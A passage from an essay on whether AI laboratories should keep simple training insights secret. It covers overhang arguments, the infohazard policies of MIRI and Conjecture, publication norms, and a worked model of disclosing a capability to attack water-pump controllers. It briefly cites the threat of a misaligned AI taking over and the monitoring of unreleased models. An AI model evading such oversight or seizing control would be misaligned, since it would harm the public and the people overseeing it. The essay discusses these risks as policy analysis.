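The Manhattan Project seems to be a counterexample. It was secret, yet it produced a bomb in three years and gave up at least one favoured plan that turned out to be wrong. Los Alamos had planned to make a bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors gives off so many stray neutrons that such a bomb would go off too early and fizzle. Robert Oppenheimer abandoned the design in July and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which many of his colleagues had at first doubted.

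Kantrowitz answered that corruption takes time to spread. Scientists who leave open research for secret work in an emergency bring their open habits with them, so secrecy can work for a short time. Oppenheimer also tried to keep the rules light. *Secrecy versus Openness*, a summary of a historical talk, quotes his November 1943 promise to make the procedure "as little burdensome as possible". Scientists at Los Alamos could criticise each other's plans, so they needed outside critics less.

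Stricter secrecy elsewhere in the project nearly caused an accident. Richard Feynman recalled in a 1975 lecture that staff at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium, were storing it dangerously. Army officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs and thought smaller amounts were safe. Nobody had told them the simple fact that water slows neutrons down, so far less uranium can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. Segrè noticed the danger on a visit, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to the engineers, who then changed the plant's design.

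The history of cryptography tests Kantrowitz's theory over a longer period, with mixed results. GCHQ and its predecessor had worked in secret for about 50 years when GCHQ staff invented public-key cryptography, so long secrecy evidently didn't stop the agency from having new ideas. Its failure to deploy the invention fits Kantrowitz's claim that new ideas get stuck in hierarchies, but slow computers are enough to explain it. Kantrowitz gave few examples and admitted that researchers like him are biased toward openness.

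His argument probably applies more to an AI company's safety measures than to its products. He worried about operations that escape both public scrutiny and "free marketplace control". If a company keeps using a bad training method, its models fall behind and customers leave. But customers can't see whether it monitors its unreleased models properly, so an error there could last much longer.

### Overhang

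Some AI safety researchers worry that leaving an idea unused makes later progress more sudden. Models and chips keep improving in the meantime, so whoever eventually uses the idea will apply it to much stronger models. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, helped the 2020 version of GPT-3 far less than the 2022 version. If nobody had thought of it until 2022, people would have seen only the larger jump.

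Paul Christiano used this argument to defend his work on RLHF. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Rohin Shah's version, which is about slowing AI in general. He argues that if chips and methods keep improving while developers hold back, it will be easier for a misaligned AI built later to take over.

In reply to that post, Christiano roughly estimated the effect of something that makes AI look a year more advanced today. He thought it plausible that this would bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because building chips, raising money and training people would still take time. The world would then lose a year of preparation now but get half a year back later, when researchers can study models closer to being dangerous. If a later year is worth twice as much as an earlier one, the two effects cancel out.

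The same reasoning works for other numbers. Suppose publishing an idea brings some ability forward by $d$ years and powerful AI forward by $rd$ years. The time before the ability appears shrinks by $d$, and the time between it and powerful AI grows by $(1-r)d$. If a later year is worth $v$ times as much as an earlier one, publication helps when

$$v > \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Later years must be worth more than twice as much as earlier ones if $r = 0.5$, and more than ten times as much if $r = 0.9$. If $r$ is 1 or more, publication shortens the time before powerful AI without lengthening the later period, so it can't help in this way.

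Conjecture replies in its post that closing an overhang just means advancing AI, and that nobody knows which abilities are safe in which models. Shah answered that Christiano hadn't denied the first point, since he was describing a benefit of such advances. A commenter suggested that closing an overhang is clearly good if the gap is almost certain to close anyway and closing it early doesn't attract extra investment or lead to further discoveries. In the formula, $r$ is 1 if the unused idea is the only thing still needed for powerful AI, and it can exceed 1 if an impressive demonstration attracts enough money.

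People also disagree about $v$. *A note about differential technological development* argues that some theoretical safety work has to be done in sequence, and might even need a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished theory and can see beyond its limits. Such work needs calendar time, so early years are valuable too. Others point out that safety researchers had years before GPT-3 and, with no comparable AI to study, produced little that applies to today's models.

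Christiano thought that faster progress had probably been harmful since about GPT-3, though less harmful than it seems. But he thought keeping developers ignorant of RLHF or chain-of-thought was a particularly poor way to slow AI down, because they can catch up on such simple ideas quickly. That is a good reason not to put much value on delaying a simple trick by a few months. It is a weaker argument for publicising something like GPT-3, which led companies to spend money they might otherwise have kept.

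### Who gets to judge the risk

The overhang argument concerns ideas that nobody uses. A company usually uses its secret ideas, so only people outside the company are surprised. For about ten months, OpenAI knew it could train a much better reasoner, while governments and university researchers were planning for weaker models.

Outsiders who don't know what a company knows have to decide whom to believe. Kantrowitz saw this happen with Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles. Whether it could work depended on the decoys an enemy might use, and research on decoys was secret. The public debate became a contest between experts who drew opposite conclusions from information nobody else could see. In December 2026, organisations similarly had to decide how quickly to replace their cryptography without knowing what Anthropic and OpenAI had broken.

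Defenders of secrecy can answer that wider knowledge would bring more companies into the race, and that three developers can agree to slow down more easily than thirty. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expects openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but finds the long-term effects harder to judge. He thinks sharing safety techniques and goals looks good over both periods, but sharing scientific results and code could make the race so close that any leader who delayed for safety would risk being overtaken.

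Most people who read about a resource-limited idea lack the resources to use it and can only judge what it means, so telling them is harmless. But the few who can use it are the leading company's rivals, and they read the same papers. A company can partly avoid this problem by publishing what its models can do and how fast they are improving, while keeping the method secret.

### How much silence one sentence needs

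Kantrowitz thought the government could keep the design of a particular decoy secret and still publish the research around it. That works less well when the secret is a single sentence. Suppose a rival can think of about a thousand simple ideas that might explain a company's lead. Ten yes-or-no clues, each ruling out half the remaining ideas, would identify the right one, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A recipe with ten settings, with ten possible values each, has ten billion combinations, and ten such clues would still leave about ten million.

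Keeping a simple insight secret may require a company to say nothing about a whole area of research, because clues in a safety paper, an evaluator's report or a job advertisement could give the insight away. For example, suppose a company discovers that leaving out one kind of text halves the cost of training. It can't publish a study of how that text affects the model's honesty, and an evaluator can't describe the training data in full.

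The size of that area depends on how closely safety research and general progress are connected. A recent LessWrong post, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, warns that AI needs many of the same skills for safety research as for building better AI. It cites the prompt "let's think step by step", which began as a way to get more out of existing models and later inspired new training methods. A commenter replies that this example is an exception, and that training on one kind of task usually doesn't improve a model much at others. If the commenter is right, companies could publish much of their safety work without revealing much about how to build better AI.

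A short secret also makes companies warier of evaluators, who could remember all of it. But a company that keeps only one sentence secret can let its staff argue freely about everything else, which avoids most of the problems Kantrowitz described.

The harm to safety also depends on what the secret idea does. If it only makes training cheaper, evaluators can test the resulting model much as they would have tested a more expensive one. RLHF and reasoning training change how a model behaves and how it can fail, so evaluators who don't know about them may look for the wrong failures. A company that wants to keep some ideas secret would therefore do less harm by hiding how it saves compute than by hiding how it shapes its models' behaviour.

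## What should publication norms and infohazard policies ask of a simple idea?

A researcher who thinks of a one-sentence idea may mention it over lunch before anyone has decided whether to keep it secret. Some organisations have therefore written rules in advance, but they wrote them mostly for papers, projects and code. The rules therefore don't always suit an idea that anyone can remember and repeat elsewhere.

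### Secrecy by default

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Its director, Nate Soares, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. MIRI would keep results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

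Soares worried that a better theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. Some insights might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks how wrong a computed number could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so an AI insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Others might be like probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but gave rise to machine learning. It can take years to find out which kind an insight is, so Soares wanted the option of delaying publication for a very long time.

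He also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They brainstormed more freely at closed retreats, where everyone had agreed not to share anything outside the group. Under the new policy, they could share ideas with colleagues first and worry about the dangers only when somebody proposed releasing them.

Soares argued that outsiders would lose little if MIRI kept its work secret, because the work resembled Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the ideas into a few equations. That argument doesn't cover an insight that is a single idea, since it is already condensed. But a default of secrecy does suit simple ideas, because it protects them before anyone has noticed that they matter, and nobody can take an idea back once someone has posted it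 online.

Soares conceded that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed it as an experiment that "generates data for the community", according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). MIRI reported slow progress on the secret research in 2020 and later made policy and communications its top focus. The experiment produced little data, and outsiders can't tell whether there was ever a dangerous idea for the policy to contain.

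### Labels and access lists

Conjecture wrote more detailed rules in 2022. Its staff labelled each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while whole groups, such as another safety organisation, could know about a private one. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Connor Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", had to justify any refusal.

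Loosening a label was harder. Every member and the coordinator had to agree before a secret project could become private. Publishing a private project required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This directly addresses the unilateralist's curse, since any one member can stop the others from publishing, so a single optimist can't act alone.

The remedy makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it, as a commenter noticed when Conjecture published the policy. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, five members will all agree 59 percent of the time, but twenty will all agree only 12 percent of the time. Yet a secret that twenty people know is more likely to leak, so there is less reason to keep it.

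Conjecture admitted that ideas are "very hard to keep track of and make secret", and tried to attach each one to a project or a folder of code. That works for a recipe, but a one-sentence idea about training is probably useful in several projects, and a person who moves between them will still know it.

In one of the policy's examples, an employee meets somebody with an idea related to a secret project. The employee may not discuss the secret but may find out how far along the other person is. This would be valuable as direct evidence of how quickly outsiders rediscover ideas. But the policy has no rule for releasing a secret once outsiders have it. For simple ideas, it would make sense to set an expiry date on the secrecy and to reconsider it whenever an outsider states the idea.

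Conjecture's employees could say only that they were working on something secret. A former MIRI researcher has complained that staff there were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on. The complaint seems fair, since knowing who has a secret project reveals almost nothing about the idea. Conjecture's rule protects the idea about as well and is easier on staff.

### Advice for people who publish

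Most AI researchers work under no such policy. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, advises them to state in their papers how large their contribution is, discuss its possible consequences and report how much compute they used. It also recommends that research leaders consider risks early and praise people who point them out. Conferences should judge whether authors have thought about consequences, and a separate panel should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

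The white paper suggests that authors think harder about consequences when their contribution is larger. A simple idea could escape this scrutiny because it may look like a small contribution. "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners", which added "Let's think step by step" to a question, could honestly have described its idea as a small change to a prompt. Ideas about training can also have so many possible uses that nobody could list the consequences. The white paper's example is a new gradient-descent technique, a way of adjusting a model's parameters.

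If the panel did find a paper too risky, it could remove parts, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people, as Partnership on AI suggests. These measures protect detailed instructions, but if the danger lies in a single sentence, the panel has to either let the paper through or block it.

The advice to report compute is more useful here, because the figure helps outsiders estimate who could afford to copy the work. Rivals can also use it to see what they would have to spend.

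Nobody knows how well authors would obey such a panel. In the United States, a biosecurity board once recommended removing details from research on a dangerous flu virus, then reversed itself after the authors revised their manuscript. The white paper also warns that outsiders find it hard to tell a company's safety concerns from its wish to protect valuable property.

### Six months at DeepMind

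Google DeepMind's publication rules are openly commercial. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals before publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked some papers completely, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad, which protects the company's reputation and has nothing to do with dangerous ideas.

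The earlier model gives an idea of what a six-month embargo achieves. If outsiders find the idea at a rate of $L$ per year, an embargo of $E$ years delays a rival who is ready to use it by an average of

$$\frac{1 - e^{-LE}}{L}.$$

With $E = 0.5$ and $L = 0.2$, the delay is 5.7 months. With $L = 2$, which matches Cottier's estimate for scaling, it is 3.8 months. A rival who needs another six months to find the money usually isn't delayed.

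Other large laboratories also publish less than they used to, and some want a say in what outside evaluators publish, as Reuters found. But rules about documents don't control what employees remember when they change jobs.

### Should people stop publishing ideas about AI?

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an AI safety researcher, urged others to stop publishing ideas about AI. Under Leake's proposal, trusted safety researchers could share ideas privately, and anyone without a safe way to do so should keep quiet. Leake argues that safety research has to succeed before somebody builds an AI that nobody can control. Almost any insight into AI also helps the people trying to make it more powerful, who are far more numerous and have far more money.

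Leake also rejected the defence that an idea is already public, because people don't give every public idea the attention it deserves, and each new mention makes somebody a little more likely to act on it. This seems to be the best part of the argument, since chain-of-thought prompting and scaling were both public long before most laboratories took them seriously.

The same history, though, supports a commenter's reply that researchers ignore most ideas because there are too many, and that the valuable thing is knowing which ones are correct. Baidu's scaling curves didn't start a race even though they came with experiments, so a speculative forum post without experiments is even less likely to start one.

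Another commenter argued that more than ten times as many people were working on making AI more capable as on making it safer, so capabilities research would grow by less than 10 percent even if every safety researcher switched to it. If secrecy halved the speed of safety research, the loss would therefore be much larger than any harm secrecy could prevent. But this calculation assumes that one person's ideas are worth about as much as another's. That assumption is weakest for single-idea insights, since a few people can occasionally find something that matters to the whole industry. Leake's supporters cite RLHF as an example, although its importance is still in dispute.

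A commenter who otherwise opposed the proposal made one exception, saying that someone who discovers a simple trick that improves training, confirmed in small experiments, should think again before publishing it. So the two sides nearly agree about proven single-idea insights. They disagree about everything else people write about AI, where Leake's rule would have all the drawbacks of secrecy and protect much less.

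### Ideas that somebody else thinks are dangerous

*Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes a narrower rule, under which someone who is told an idea in confidence should keep it secret if the colleague who shared it considers it an exfohazard, even if the listener disagrees. An exfohazard is information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous once many people know it.

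Safety researchers disagree about which ideas are dangerous. Some of them are probably closer to the truth than others, but nobody knows who. If everyone repeated whatever they thought was harmless, either the truly dangerous ideas would get out or people would confide only in those who already agreed with them.

Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid someone from mentioning birds by declaring birds an exfohazard. The post therefore exempts anything the listener already knew or later discovers independently. A commenter suggested refining this so that a listener who would have found the idea a week later only has to keep quiet for a week.

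This exception is hard to apply to simple ideas. Someone who hears a good one-sentence idea often feels that it was obvious and that they would soon have thought of it themselves. Hearing it may also steer their research toward finding it again, as the post acknowledges. Dated research notes would help. If the idea isn't in the notes from before the conversation, the listener should assume it came from the colleague.

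Under the rule, only the person who shared the idea can ask for silence. This answers a commenter's objection that Bob could silence Alice's research by worrying about it. With that limit, the rule places little burden on anyone. It also makes it safer to consult someone before publishing, as people facing the unilateralist's curse should do.

### Attackers and defenders

Publishing a dangerous idea can also help people protect themselves from it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that the balance between harm and protection differs from field to field, so AI researchers shouldn't simply copy the disclosure norms of computer security.

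Publishing an idea helps attackers only if they can use it and would not have learned it otherwise. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the idea but not to discover it. Whether defenders gain depends on whether a defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Software does well by this test because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Locks do worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Nuclear weapons do worst, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a bomb.

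Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like the lock's, are harder to fix than a software flaw. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can fix. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

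Some researchers who published text generators in 2019 took the opposite view. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" argued for releasing Grover, a model that writes fake news, because attackers could easily build their own and defenders needed examples to study. Grover did help detect machine-written text. But when the researchers filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, and an attacker with the same detector could do this filtering before publishing.

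The paper covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out races between companies and the general benefits of open science, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish something like scaling, which had no particular attacker and couldn't be patched. The Goldilocks zone is still a useful concept for such cases, and Google and DeepMind were in it before GPT-3.

The paper also rejects the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and advises researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible for people who might follow a common norm, because the norm can never start if ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to. But some discoverers will ignore any norm, and the secret will end when one of them publishes the idea. A laboratory that wants to know how long its silence would keep the idea secret should therefore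 count those people in $L$, and try to reach an agreement with the rest.

### Five questions for the discoverer

The history of earlier secrets suggests five questions for anyone with a simple idea.

| Question | Silence is worth more if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Are others likely to find it soon? | Few outsiders want what it offers | Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years |
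| What do rivals lack? | They have the money but lack the idea or don't believe in it | Google and DeepMind before GPT-3 |
| Will a product reveal it? | It only makes training cheaper | Users could see o1 pause to think, but can't see what a training run cost |
| How many people must keep quiet? | Very few | In the earlier model, 100 possible leakers remove most of the delay |
| Who needs it for defence? | Nobody, or a few people who can be told privately | Everyone who uses the weakened cryptography has to replace it |

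Suppose a laboratory finds that one small change in training makes a model much better at breaking into the controllers that run water pumps. Outsiders would find the change at a rate of 0.3 per year. Ten employees know about it, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking it, which adds 0.2 and brings the total rate to $L = 0.5$ per year. The laboratory won't sell the model. Attackers can already afford to use the idea. Once the waterworks hear of the danger, they need nine months to replace their controllers.

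If the laboratory publishes, attackers can act at once, and the waterworks are exposed for nine months. If it tells nobody, the secret lasts two years on average. The waterworks are then still exposed for nine months, or longer if the attackers find the idea first and don't announce it.

The laboratory could also warn the waterworks privately. Say that this means telling 20 more people, who are as discreet as the employees. They add 0.4 to $L$, which becomes 0.9. The waterworks are now exposed only if the secret gets out before they finish. If they need $D$ years, their average exposure is the chance that the secret is already out, added up over every moment until they are ready:

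$$\int_0^D \left(1 - e^{-Lt}\right)dt = D - \frac{1 - e^{-LD}}{L}.$$

With $D = 0.75$ and $L = 0.9$, the average exposure is about eleven weeks, so the laboratory should warn the waterworks and otherwise keep quiet. That answer doesn't depend much on the guesses about leaks and rediscovery. Even with $L = 3$, the average exposure would be a little over five months, still much less than nine months.

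Now change one fact. The idea works only in very large models, and attackers won't be able to afford one for two years.

| What the laboratory does | Exposure if attackers can afford it now | Exposure if attackers need two years |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes | 9 months | None |
| Tells nobody | 9 months, starting about two years later | 4 months on average |
| Warns the waterworks privately | 11 weeks on average | None |

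If the laboratory publishes, the waterworks finish preparing 15 months before anyone can attack them. If it tells nobody, there is a 37 percent chance that the secret lasts longer than the two years, in which case the waterworks start preparing only on the day attackers can strike. A private warning protects the waterworks it reaches just as well as publication would, but the laboratory may not know about every small town with the same pumps. Because the idea has become resource-limited, the best choice changes from secrecy to publication.

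This assumes that publication doesn't help attackers find the money sooner. It could, but the waterworks would be in danger only if publication cut the attackers' time from two years to less than nine months.

The case is unusually clear because somebody can build a defence in a known time. When an idea merely halves the cost of training, there is nothing to patch, and the laboratory has to weigh a lead of perhaps six months against what outsiders would have learned from a paper. The five questions still help the laboratory estimate its lead, but they don't help it judge whether that lead makes the world better off.

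### Between silence and publication

A laboratory can wait to publish, as DeepMind does. OpenAI's delays with GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggest that waiting slows others down. It works best with a purpose and an end date, such as the day the waterworks are ready. Waiting to disclose a software flaw has become riskier because AI now helps several people find the same one.

Telling the affected people first is standard practice in computer security, where one company can often fix a flaw for everybody. It is harder when there are many defenders, because warning them all can give outsiders a clue, as the NSA's warning did in December 2026.

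Safety researchers have wanted something similar for ideas. *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* calls for a website where an author could choose who may read each post, since people trusted with one idea shouldn't automatically see all the others. In 2024 Leake wrote that no such infrastructure existed yet. One of Leake's critics recommended small groups that stay together for years, share ideas internally and release them in stages. Gregory Breit's committee did something comparable with fission papers in 1940, though Flerov noticed that the papers were missing.

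An author can also publish without drawing attention, as OpenAI did for a few weeks with its dry paper on GPT-3. Specialists could still read that paper, so publishing quietly probably hides an idea from investors and the public better than from the rivals who could use it. Playing down a result to protect it also conflicts with the Partnership on AI's advice to state clearly how important a contribution is, and it misleads the reviewers who are supposed to judge the risks.

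When an idea is expensive to act on, there is better evidence for publishing it and withholding only the demonstration. With both scaling and RLHF, most companies that could afford to act waited until they saw an impressive model. Withholding the demonstration therefore lets outsiders study the idea and prepare for it while most rivals remain unconvinced. Google did the reverse with its quantum circuits, announcing the result and hiding the method, and this worked badly.

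This approach fails when a demonstration takes few resources, as it did for chain-of-thought prompting and, in a small model, for reasoning training. It is also expensive for a company that needs customers, and the news may get out anyway. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies thought some models too dangerous to release. If the companies withhold those models, rivals won't see what the models can do, but they already know there is something to look for.
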